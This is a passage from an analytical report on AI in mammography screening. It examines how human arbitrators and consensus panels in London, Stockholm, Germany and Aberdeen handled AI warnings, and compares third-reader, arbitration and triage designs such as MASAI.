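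Always following the AI would have been a poor remedy. It would have prevented the dismissal of all 93 cancers, but it would also have recalled another 2,307 women without cancer, about 25 for each of those cancers. The AI arm actually had four recalls of women without cancer for each cancer found. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%, more than any assessment clinic in the study had to handle.

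### Where the AI had drawn its boxes

A recommendation to recall can be right about the woman and wrong about the place. If the AI marks a harmless spot in a breast that has a cancer elsewhere, a count of women credits it with a detection, but the arbitrators see a box around nothing suspicious. To check for this, expert readers who took no part in the arbitrations marked the true location of 94.5% of the cancers. Warren and colleagues could then compare the boxes with the cancers for 84 of the 93 women:

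- For 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but also other places.
- Four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one correctly and missed another.
- For 36, it had marked only the wrong place.

The arbitrators are hard to blame in those 36 cases (43%), because they checked the area the AI had marked and correctly saw no cancer there. A recall might still have led to a diagnosis if the clinic had examined the rest of the breast, but the staff might equally have cleared the marked area and sent the woman home reassured.

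The AI's early warnings often had misplaced boxes, regardless of what the arbitrators decided. In the five-centre study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those cases but the cancer itself in only 58.1%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. The test was lenient, since a box could count as correct if it overlapped the experts' box by more than a tenth of the total area covered by the two boxes. If only correctly placed marks count, the AI's sensitivity in the London data falls from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

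The problem seems much smaller with cancers that already show clearly. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that a different AI located all but 4% of the malignant lesions in a test set. However, in five breasts with eight malignant lesions, the AI scored the breast high enough for a recall but correctly located only half of the lesions.

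That leaves 48 women for whom the AI correctly marked at least one cancer but the arbitrators overruled it. Up to 13 of them may have had screen-detected cancers, so between 35 and 48 chances of earlier detection were lost, or about one per 1,000 women screened. This is not trivial, given that the second human reader in the Dutch study of double reading added 0.8 cancers per 1,000.

It may still overstate what the arbitrators missed. For later cancers, the experts used the diagnostic images, where they had them, to mark where the cancer would have been on the screening image. A box there shows that the AI chose the right place, but there may have been nothing for a person to see. The experts also graded each lesion as very subtle, subtle or obvious. A breakdown of those grades for the 48 would give a better idea of how many cancers an attentive pair could have recognised.

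### Why the pairs overruled correct warnings

Warren and colleagues offer several explanations. The best supported is that the arbitrators could see earlier images, which the AI could not use. Earlier images existed for 70 of the 93 women (75.3%), compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. For 46 of the 70 (65.7%), the pair of arbitrators said that these images had changed their decision. In about half of the 93 cases, then, comparison with earlier images seems to have contributed to the decision not to recall a woman who had cancer or later developed it.

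The pairs gave the same answer for 60.0% of all the AI-arm cases with earlier images, so they did not rely on those images much more in the cases they got wrong. Comparing new images with earlier ones usually works, but it can miss cancers that grow slowly or are not yet visible. The comparison with all arbitrated cases is also weak, because nearly all of those women had no cancer. The AI-flagged cancers that arbitrators did recall would make a better control group.

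Evidence from live screening supports the importance of earlier images. In Aberdeen, where de Vries and colleagues had staff review women whom only the AI had recommended for recall, the reviewers recorded why they turned down 1,290 of these recommendations. In 53.6% of cases, they saw no notable change from the earlier images. In 30.2%, the AI had marked something with benign features, and in 7.0% it had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Only 2.4% were turned down because the reviewers could see no lesion. These women have not yet completed three years of follow-up, so it is too early to say how many of the dismissals were mistakes.

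Surplus boxes are another possible explanation. The AI drew an average of 1.27 wrong boxes per woman among the 93, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the second group includes many women whom the AI did not flag and who therefore had no boxes. Among the women with cancer whom the AI flagged, the average works out at about 0.86. Some of the remaining difference follows from how the cases are defined, since all the boxes are wrong when the AI has marked only the wrong place.

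A pair of arbitrators who see three boxes, two of them around harmless spots, may well lose confidence in the third. But this cannot explain their decisions about the 24 women for whom the AI marked only the cancer. The arbitrators also saw far fewer wrong boxes than users of older computer aids did. The AI drew 0.12 per woman without cancer, compared with 1.59 per case in an earlier British study of such an aid.

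Arbitrators also had no way to find out why the AI had marked a spot. Human readers left notes and a sketch, and a reader who wrote "new since last time" told them what to look for. The AI gave only a rectangle. Kelly and colleagues report that the NHS screening software required a reason for every recall, which the AI could not supply. No pair saw a reason from the AI, so it is unknown whether one would have changed any of the 93 decisions.

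### Low trust, and whether it was a mistake

In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 arbitrators who responded said that they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five answers. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one trusted it very much. When asked where it was unreliable, 12 said that it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 said that it was unreliable in cases with earlier images. Among the 93 women, the pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of cases, compared with 48% across the AI arm. We can learn little about the cause from this difference, because people who have just rejected a recommendation will naturally say that they disliked it.

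Xi and Golden, who work for Google, which built the system, treat trust as a large part of the problem. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), they call the 93 cases a downside of arbitration and recommend research on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. Their remedy is better suited to the women whose cancers the AI had located than to the 36 for whom it had marked only the wrong place. More trusting arbitrators would have sent those 36 women to the clinic because of a harmless spot.

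The arbitrators also had good reason for caution. About one in eight of the women whom the AI flagged had cancer, counting cancers found up to 39 months later. Across both arms, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer, or about 14 for each woman with cancer. Someone who sees that many false alarms will learn to decide against recall, and the AI's early warnings looked much like its false alarms. The number of boxes did little to separate the two, because its distribution in women with later cancers was closer to that in women without cancer than to that in women with screen-detected cancers.

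A French experiment helps separate distrust of a machine from doubts about what it has marked. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each saw a first reader's boxes on every case, and the boxes looked the same whether they came from the AI or a radiologist. One random draw determined the source of the boxes, and another determined whether the second reader was told the source.

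Knowing whether a person or the AI had read first made the radiologists more critical. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. They were also about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person. However, on 13 occasions they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, and they never dismissed one that a human first reader had marked. They knew the source on seven of those 13 occasions.

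The dismissals were split evenly between cases where the radiologists knew that the boxes came from an AI and cases where they did not. This suggests that the cancers were hard to recognise, rather than that the radiologists distrusted the AI. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. But 13 cases are too few to be sure. The radiologists also had no earlier images, the share of women with cancer was far higher than in screening, and one of the paper's authors works for the AI's manufacturer.

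Distrust of AI may still play a part elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that Swedish consensus panels also gave an AI's warnings less weight than a radiologist's. The London study cannot measure this directly, because the AI and the human first reader flagged different women. A direct test would show every pair the same image with the same box on it, but tell some pairs that the box came from a colleague and others that it came from the AI.

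### How far the simulations were off

Kelly and colleagues modelled a gain from AI by counting every cancer flagged before arbitration. In the London data, most of a gain counted this way disappeared after arbitration. The AI arm had 17% more cancers than the human arm before arbitration (473 compared with 403) and 2.6% more afterwards (356 compared with 347).

Some simulations, such as the one in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, assumed that the AI was always overruled when both original readers had cleared a woman. This assumption erred in the opposite direction, because real arbitrating pairs sometimes sided with the AI. The London outcome falls between the two assumptions, but much closer to the one in which the AI is always overruled.

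Some simulations did not predict a gain. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* notes that second readers in its Danish programme were more experienced than first readers and better at detecting cancer. Replacing the second readers with AI could therefore be expected to lower the detection rate, though a different AI threshold or pool of readers might change that result. A forecast for one service is not a safe guide to another, even before considering how arbitrators will behave.

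The human arm also shows how much arbitration varies without any AI. When the new pairs judged the old cases again, they cleared 26 women whose cancers the NHS had found and recalled 21 whose cancers it had not found at the time. Changing the arbitrators altered the result for about 47 of the 723 women with cancer, while the two arms of the study differed by only nine cancers. Simulations that reuse historical decisions treat each one as the only possible decision, but another pair might have decided a borderline case differently.

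The numbers may also change with experience. Nearly all the arbitrators were new to AI. After a few months of daily use, they could learn which boxes to take seriously, or they could equally learn to dismiss boxes faster, since most are false alarms. Warren and colleagues expect the readers' bias to change over time but do not predict in which direction.

### What arbitrators could be shown instead

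The study ends with a list of proposals, some of which the arbitrators supported in the survey. Warren and colleagues tested none of them, so the evidence for each is indirect.

The easiest option is to display the score that the AI already calculates for each box. A pair could then spend more time on a strong warning than on one that barely passed the threshold. The paper on the French experiment, in which radiologists dismissed correct warnings, also recommends showing confidence scores. Some evidence from Aberdeen suggests that the scores contain useful information. With a stricter threshold, the extra review there would have found ten of the 11 additional cancers and added 4% to the reading workload instead of 6%.

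However, displaying scores might do little to help arbitrators catch the cancers that matter most here. If the AI gives most later cancers low scores, as it may well do when they are hard to see, displaying the scores would encourage arbitrators to dismiss them. The researchers could check this with their existing data by comparing the scores of the 48 correctly located cancers with those of the 2,307 false alarms. If the scores are similar, displaying them will not help arbitrators tell the cancers from the false alarms.

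Letting the AI use earlier images would address the arbitrators' most common complaint. It might remove many false alarms, since more than half of the dismissals in Aberdeen were for spots that had not changed. Each remaining warning would then deserve more attention. Arbitrators would also have one less reason to discount the AI's recalls, because they currently know that they have seen earlier images that the AI did not use. But this would be a new AI and would need its own test with real arbitrators. It might also learn to ignore unchanged spots as people do, including the few that turn out to be cancer.

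The AI could also label each box with the type of abnormality, so that arbitrators know whether to look for a mass or a cluster of calcium, and it could draw fewer surplus boxes. Drawing fewer boxes has a clearer use, as 20 of the 84 women with a known location had a correct box among wrong ones. However, the evidence that surplus boxes distract arbitrators is only a correlation, and a stricter threshold will also remove some correct boxes.

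Feedback on outcomes is meant to teach arbitrators when to believe the AI. The London readers had seen 100 worked examples before they started, and most still only "somewhat trusted" the AI at the end. Regular feedback from their own service might do more, but an arbitrator who dismisses the AI's warning today may not learn for three years that the woman had cancer. A service could shorten the wait by using old cases with known outcomes, including some in which the AI was right and the arbitrators were wrong. The French study gives only loose support for feedback. It shows that second readers respond to information about where an opinion came from, but it gave them no feedback on their decisions.

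The most radical proposal would let the AI bypass arbitration when its score is very high. Warren and colleagues take the idea from *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective analysis of a system that scores each examination between 0 and 1 and triggers a "safety net" above an upper threshold. In London, such a rule might have led to the recall of some of the 13 screen-detected cancers that arbitrators dismissed, and it would have spared arbitrators some obvious cases. It could have caught interval and next-round cancers only if their scores were very high. It would also remove the human check on false alarms with very high scores, so a service would have to know how many of the AI's highest scores are false alarms and recheck after every change of equipment.

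Warren and colleagues mention that, instead of choosing between recall and a clear result, a service could offer some women an earlier next screen or an additional type of scan. This might suit a woman whose images look harmless to two experts but not to the AI, because the arbitrators would not have to decide at once who is right. It would require extra appointments, though. If every overruled AI warning led to one, the London centres would have had to offer about 2,400 extra appointments for the sake of 93 cancers.

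The team running EDITH, a trial now under way in the UK, will have to choose among these options. In a news article for Imperial College London, O'Hare quotes the radiologist Fiona Gilbert, a co-author of the study, as saying that the arbitration results will help the team decide what to do when the AI recommends a recall and the human reader does not.

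## Adding the AI as a third reader: whose warning is believed

The London arbitrators overruled most of the AI's early warnings, but the study could not show whether they would have taken the same warnings more seriously from a colleague. Some screening programmes have produced better evidence on this question by keeping both human readers and adding the AI as a third.

Adding an AI as a third reader saves no human readings and creates more arbitration, so it doesn't help a service that is short of staff. But it can find extra cancers, and it lets researchers compare how the same panels handle warnings from people and from a machine.

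### Testing several pairings on the same women

Suppose two radiologists and an AI read every woman's images without seeing each other's opinions, and a panel discusses each case that any of them flags. Staff then follow the flagged cases through to recall, biopsy and diagnosis. Researchers can work out how one radiologist and the AI would have done as a pair by counting only the cases that at least one of the two flagged. They can do the same for two radiologists without AI, or for the AI alone. Every combination reads images from the same women, so differences in the women's ages or cancer rates can't explain differences in the results.

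Women whom all three readers clear have no further tests, so researchers can compare how many cancers each combination of readers found but cannot calculate its sensitivity. The panel also makes only one decision per case, knowing all three opinions. A result for "one radiologist and the AI" therefore relies on decisions by people who also knew the other radiologist's opinion.

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, used this design between April 2021 and June 2022. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. The AI was Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, which paid part of the trial's costs. Two radiologists held each consensus discussion.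 They could see the AI's overall score for the examination, plus an outline and a score for each suspicious spot, whereas the London arbitrators had seen only boxes.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

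One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. The trial's non-inferiority margin was a 15% relative reduction in cancers detected. The researchers chose it because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists.

Subtracting the rows of the table shows where the gain came from. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI removed 1,030 cases that only this radiologist had flagged, which had led to 160 recalls and eight detected cancers. It added 1,898 cases that only the AI had flagged, which had led to 87 recalls and 19 detected cancers. The net result was 11 more cancers detected and 73 fewer recalls.

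The exchange added only 868 discussions and saved 55,581 readings, or one extra discussion for every 64 readings saved. In the five NHS services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the ratio was one for every 25. One reason for the difference is that Swedish panels, like the arbitrators at the all-recalls centre in London, already discuss every case that either reader flags.

The result for the AI alone is harder to interpret, because the panels that reduced 3,162 AI flags to 861 recalls knew what two radiologists had thought of each case. The result suggests that a service with no human readers before the panel could find almost as many cancers with 47% fewer recalls. Without the radiologists' opinions, however, the panels might have recalled many more women or dismissed more of the cancers.

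### What the panels did with each kind of warning

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025), a second analysis of the trial, sorted the flagged cases by who had flagged them. It covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the main report. Because the missing women account for 513 flagged cases and 34 cancers, many of them may have reported a lump, which the 2023 paper treated as a reason for a separate analysis.

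| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled after discussion | Cancers found | Positive predictive value of recall | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
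| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28.3 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet the women they recalled on the AI's warning were more than six times as likely to have cancer. This contrast made the study well known, but the positive predictive value depends on how selective the panel is as well as on how good the warning was. The last column takes out part of that effect by counting all flags:

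cancers per flag = share of flags recalled × positive predictive value

This gives about 1.0 cancer per 100 flags for the AI (4.6% × 22%) and about 0.5 for one radiologist (14.2% × 3.4%). The AI's sixfold advantage per recall shrinks to twofold per flag, and that estimate rests on only 28 cancers. If the two kinds of flag were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 would occur by chance nearly one time in ten.

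The AI's advantage shrinks further if only invasive cancers count. The others are in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some of them would never cause harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the positive predictive value for invasive cancer was 13% for AI-only flags and 3.07% for flags by one radiologist. That is about 10 or 11 invasive cancers for the AI and eight for the radiologists, from almost the same number of flags.

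### Whether the gap shows distrust

Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, took the gap in recalls as a measure of trust and wrote that radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than the AI's. Dembrower and colleagues were more careful. AuntMinnie reports that they described a "differential reliance" on the two sources and warned that it might reduce the benefit of AI, but added that the AI may simply have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

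The high positive predictive value of AI-only recalls does not show that the panels should have recalled more of these women, although it seems to support the charge of distrust. The 22% who had cancer is an average for the women the panels did recall. Whether to recall the next woman depends on how likely she was to have cancer, which cannot be inferred from that average.

Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer appears to be above 2%, whether the AI or a radiologist flagged her. The AI's flags include 20 cases that look clearly suspicious once someone points to the spot, each with an 80% chance of cancer, and 60 doubtful cases with a 3% chance. The remaining 1,800 have a 0.3% chance. The panel recalls 80 women, and about 18 of them (22%) have cancer. One radiologist's flags include 260 doubtful cases with a 3% chance, and the rest have a 0.3% chance. The panel recalls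 the 260, and 3% have cancer. The two percentages are as far apart as in Stockholm, even though the panel applied the same threshold to both groups and any further woman it recalled from either would have only a 0.3% chance of cancer.

In the real figures, the women recalled on a single radiologist's warning had an average cancer risk of 3.4%, so at least some of them had a risk no higher than that. The panels were therefore willing to recall a woman at a risk of about 3% when a colleague had flagged her. They applied a double standard if the 1,800 AI-only cases they dismissed included a recognisable group at higher risk. If all 1,800 had a 3.4% risk, about 61 of them would have cancer, a quarter as many as the trial found in the whole population.

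In London, about 4% of the women whose AI warning the arbitrators overruled had cancer or developed it during follow-up. But many of those warnings marked the wrong place, and the London team used a different AI from Stockholm's and followed the women for longer. If the 1,800 Stockholm cases were similar, the panels there dismissed at least one kind of warning that deserved attention, but this is a guess until researchers have followed up the Stockholm women.

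The groups also differed in how many radiologists the panel knew had cleared the woman. Two had done so when only the AI had flagged her, but only one when a single radiologist had flagged her. Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that two clear human readings pushed panels towards a negative decision. A third human reader who flagged a woman two colleagues had cleared might have met the same resistance, but the trial had no such reader for comparison.

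The cases with two flags offer a fairer comparison, because in both groups two readers wanted a recall and one did not. Panels recalled 57.2% of the women whom two radiologists had flagged and 38.6% of those whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged, although 61 cancers were found in the second group and nine in the first. This difference in recall is harder to explain without some preference for human opinions. Again, the 61 cancers may have been the easy ones, so the figures do not prove that the panels missed others.

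The panels' decisions may reflect too much trust in colleagues as much as too little in the AI. The panels recalled 360 women whom two radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared, and 351 did not have cancer. If the panels had accepted the AI's clear result in these cases, they would have avoided about a quarter of all recalls but missed nine of the 235 cancers. Whether that would be a good trade-off is debatable, but it is a different change from recalling more women because the AI flagged them.

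### What a follow-up would have to compare

Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers among the cases that panels had dismissed. The last women reached that point in May 2024, but the 2025 analysis does not cover interval cancers, which were left for later work. The trial can compare the 1,800 dismissed cases that only the AI had flagged with the 1,595 that only one radiologist had flagged. It cannot show how many interval cancers would have occurred under each pairing of readers, because all the women went through the same three-reader process.

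A higher rate of later cancers in the AI's group would be the first sign of a double standard. Researchers would also have to check that each cancer appeared in the area the AI had outlined, and that experts could see something there on the old image. Grouping the women by score would help too, because if the panels had recalled more women, they would presumably have started with those who had the highest scores.

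The scores alone may be a poor guide. *Radiology* published images of two of the women recalled on the AI's warning. Their scores were 73 and 54, and the trial's threshold was 53.4. The second woman had a 6 mm invasive cancer, though her score barely passed the threshold. If cancers are common just above the threshold, panels cannot safely dismiss weak warnings.

Being sure that a warning was false requires long follow-up. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a Norwegian review of images that two radiologists had cleared despite an AI score in the top 5%. The review included only women who had two further clear screening rounds, up to six years after the original examination.

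### More recalls in Germany, but no richer yield

A German study offers another way to test whether panels dismiss too many AI warnings, because its panels recalled a much larger share of the women the AI flagged. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI called Transpara to normal double reading for 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit. The two readers worked without seeing the AI's result. Cases given a score of 10, the highest possible, went to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director, who could see the score and the woman's earlier images.

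With two human readers alone, the programme would have sent 1,403 cases to the meeting, recalled 689 women and found 105 cancers. With the AI's warnings added, it sent 2,264 cases to the meeting, recalled 838 women and found 115 cancers. The AI therefore led to 861 more discussions, 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers.

The table compares these warnings with those in Stockholm and in the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, where senior staff reviewed AI warnings about women whom the normal process had cleared.

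| Place | Warnings from the AI alone (share of all women) | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value of recall | Cancers found per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 (3.4%) | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| German screening unit | 861 (5.6%) | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 (12.4%) | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20% | 0.8 |

If distrust were leading panels to dismiss many warnings about visible cancers, panels that recalled more women should find more cancers per warning. The German panels recalled nearly four times as large a share of women as the Stockholm panels but found almost the same number of cancers per warning. Most of their additional recalls seem to have been false alarms. They recalled about 15 women for each extra cancer found, compared with about five in the other two places.

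This is only weak evidence against the distrust explanation, because the yields rest on ten, 19 and 11 cancers and the studies used different AIs at different operating points in different populations. But it shows that a low positive predictive value can come from a more generous panel as easily as from a worse AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, reaches a similar conclusion about recall rates, which across six studies rose in some programmes and fell in others, apparently depending on the threshold and on how the programme settled disagreements.

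Whether extra recalls are worthwhile also depends on the type of cancer they find. Nine of the ten cancers that only the German AI flagged were invasive, and all nine belonged to a group that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman. The AI missed 13 cancers that human readers flagged, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI had replaced one of the human readers, four or five of the cancers that the three readers found between them would have been missed. The numbers are too small to establish which types of cancer an AI tends to miss.

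### GEMINI: a second look after the humans have finished

In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, NHS Grampian's readers and arbitrators reached their final decision without seeing the AI's result. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the AI's remaining warnings and saw up to three regions it had outlined. Because nobody had seen the AI's result earlier, de Vries and colleagues could be sure that the additional cancers came from this review.

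The normal process found 106 cancers among the 10,889 women. The extra review found 11 more, seven invasive and four in situ, and increased recalls by 11.3%. About one in five of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the centre's usual rate of 21.9%.

The reviewers dismissed 95.9% of the warnings, even though they were instructed to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer as well as those with clearly suspicious findings. They recalled only seven of the 848 women whose review took less than 30 seconds, and five of the 16 whose review took between two and five minutes. They evidently considered some of the warnings at length, but the review times don't show whether a short look was enough for the rest.

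In four of the 11 extra cancers, a human reader had flagged the case, but the arbitrators in the normal process had overruled that reader and cleared the woman. When the AI flagged these women too, a new group of senior readers recalled them. The AI's warning may have persuaded the senior readers, or they may have judged differently from the first arbitrators, as the London pairs sometimes did without AI. To separate these explanations, a study would have to give some dismissed cases a second review without mentioning the AI.

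The extra recalls are easier to accept if a service avoids others elsewhere. GEMINI used its records to simulate 17 arrangements. In the main one, the AI also replaced some second readings. This removed some recalls that only the second reader had wanted, almost exactly offsetting those added by the extra review. The simulated service found 10.4% more cancers than normal, with 0.8% fewer recalls. Three other arrangements reduced recalls by 2.9% to 5.6% and still found at least 8.5% more cancers.

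These results cover only the women whose images the AI could read. An IT fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and another 1,260 examinations fell outside its permitted use. The simulations also assume that a first reader would work just as carefully without a second reader. Staff of the AI's manufacturer co-wrote the study, although they had no access to the workspace where the main analysis took place.

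### Telling the second reader who read first

None of these programmes varied what the panel knew about the source of a warning. The French experiment with second readers hid the first reader's identity in half of the cases, but it had no separate arbitration.

The experiment's earlier results suggest that some of the apparent suspicion of AI came from the kinds of mistakes it made. The second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist can recognise many large deposits as harmless without knowing whether a human or the AI marked them.

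Knowing the source did, by itself, lead the second readers to correct more errors. The abstract of *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, while the results section attributes it to knowing the first reader's identity. It is therefore unclear whether a colleague's name would have had the same effect.

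Their caution was useful on balance. After adjustment for the accuracy of the first reading and other factors, the odds of a correct final decision were 58% higher when they knew the source. They had all received a summary of the AI's performance and common errors, so they had some idea of what to look for. In experiments, lone readers have instead trusted an AI too much and followed its wrong suggestions, and a service that encourages its readers to trust the AI more could increase that risk.

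But greater scrutiny did not make up for the AI's additional false alarms. The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. The recall rate, adjusted to the share of cancers in ordinary screening, would have been 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first. Both rates are far above those in real programmes, probably because the readers had no earlier images and knew they were taking part in a test.

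### A trial that hides the AI from half of the arbitrations

A trial in Leeds aimed to measure directly how much an AI's opinion influences arbitrators. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023), describes a randomised study of Mia, the same brand of AI as in Aberdeen, sponsored by its manufacturer, Kheiron. The team planned to include about 6,876 women and 1,320 arbitrations.

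Two human readers judge every woman's images without seeing Mia's opinion. In the AI arm, the protocol then compares all three opinions:

- If all three readers clear the images, the woman gets a clear result.
- If all three would recall her, the case goes to "consensus arbitration".
- If they disagree in any way, the case goes to "discordant arbitration", even if Mia alone has flagged it.

The arbitrators see all three opinions and make the final decision under the centre's usual procedure. In the control arm, they work without the AI, Mia, which analyses the images only after the main part of the study has ended. One reason the protocol gives for including both arms is to encourage careful reading, presumably so that human readers don't count on the AI to catch what they miss.

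The primary outcome is how often the arbitrators' decisions match Mia's opinion in each arm. Arbitrators in the control arm will agree with Mia some of the time because both judge the same images. If agreement is higher when arbitrators can see Mia's opinion, the difference is an estimate of its influence. Comparing the decisions with later diagnoses could show whether that influence helped.

ISRCTN lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Even once published, the results may be of little help in assessing warnings from the AI alone, which panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen dismissed more than 95% of the time. If both human readers in the control arm clear a woman, no arbitrator sees her images, so there is no decision to compare with one made after a warning from Mia alone. The cleanest comparison will be among women flagged by at least one human reader, where the AI's opinion can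 influence a decision that people were already debating.

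## Letting the AI decide how many people read an image

Triage reduces the reading workload because most images get one human reader instead of two, whereas adding a third reader increases it. Some researchers have also tested leaving the lowest-scoring images to the AI alone.

### How triage works

The AI scores each mammogram before anyone looks at it. Images that score below a threshold go to one reader, and those above it go to two. The readers see the AI's marks on suspicious areas and decide whether to recall the woman. The AI's assessment does not count as a reading, so a reader's disagreement with it does not automatically lead to arbitration, unlike when the AI replaces the second reader.

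If s is the share of women whose images get two readings, each woman needs 1 + s human readings on average instead of two. The share of readings saved is:

(1 − s) / 2

This can approach 50% but never exceed it, because every image still has at least one human reader.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in south-west Sweden tested triage in a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The AI was an earlier version of Transpara, the software used in the German third-reader study. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read images the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. In the control group, two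 radiologists read every image without AI.

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. According to the formula, about 12% of the women had two readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a similar estimate, that about 90% of examinations had only one reading.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomised 105,934 women and left 19 out of the analysis. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

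| Measure | Triage with AI marks | Two readers without AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

MASAI met its criterion for non-inferiority on interval cancers, the outcome that matters most when a service removes a reader. It did not show that triage reduces these cancers, although AusDoc's headline claims a 12% cut. The rates correspond to about 82 women with an interval cancer in the triage group and 93 in the other, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer non-luminal A interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive, but that comparison is based on even fewer cancers.

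*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a statistically significant rise in sensitivity. With interval cancers counted as missed, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% for the AI group and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% for the control group, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. If the AI group's interval cancer rate had been 1.76, the same as the control group's, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer interval cancers.

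Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Yet by the end of the screening interval, doctors had diagnosed 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the control group. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must reflect undiagnosed cancers in the control group, including some that might never have troubled the women who had them. If most of the extra cancers diagnosed in the AI group were dangerous ones caught early, that group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

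The extra detections came with few extra recalls. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

### Triage and marks arrived together

In MASAI's AI group, most women had one reader instead of the control group's two, and the readers saw the AI's marks. The trial measured the combined effect of these two changes, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

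Detection also rose in two other studies where the number of readers stayed the same, which suggests that the marks account for much of the extra detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study of a Korean programme in which one person reads each image. Radiologists there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI's help and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) found a 17.6% higher detection rate with AI in Germany, where two people still read every image.

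If the marks explain the gain, two readers who both see them might find more cancers than MASAI's triage did. Second readings of low-scoring images would then still have some value, but the better results of the whole package would hide it. A four-group trial could settle this by testing triage and full double reading, each with and without marks. MASAI's comparison is the useful one for a service that must cut readings anyway. A service with enough radiologists would also want to know what it loses by dropping the second reading of low-scoring images.

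### Disagreements that can no longer happen

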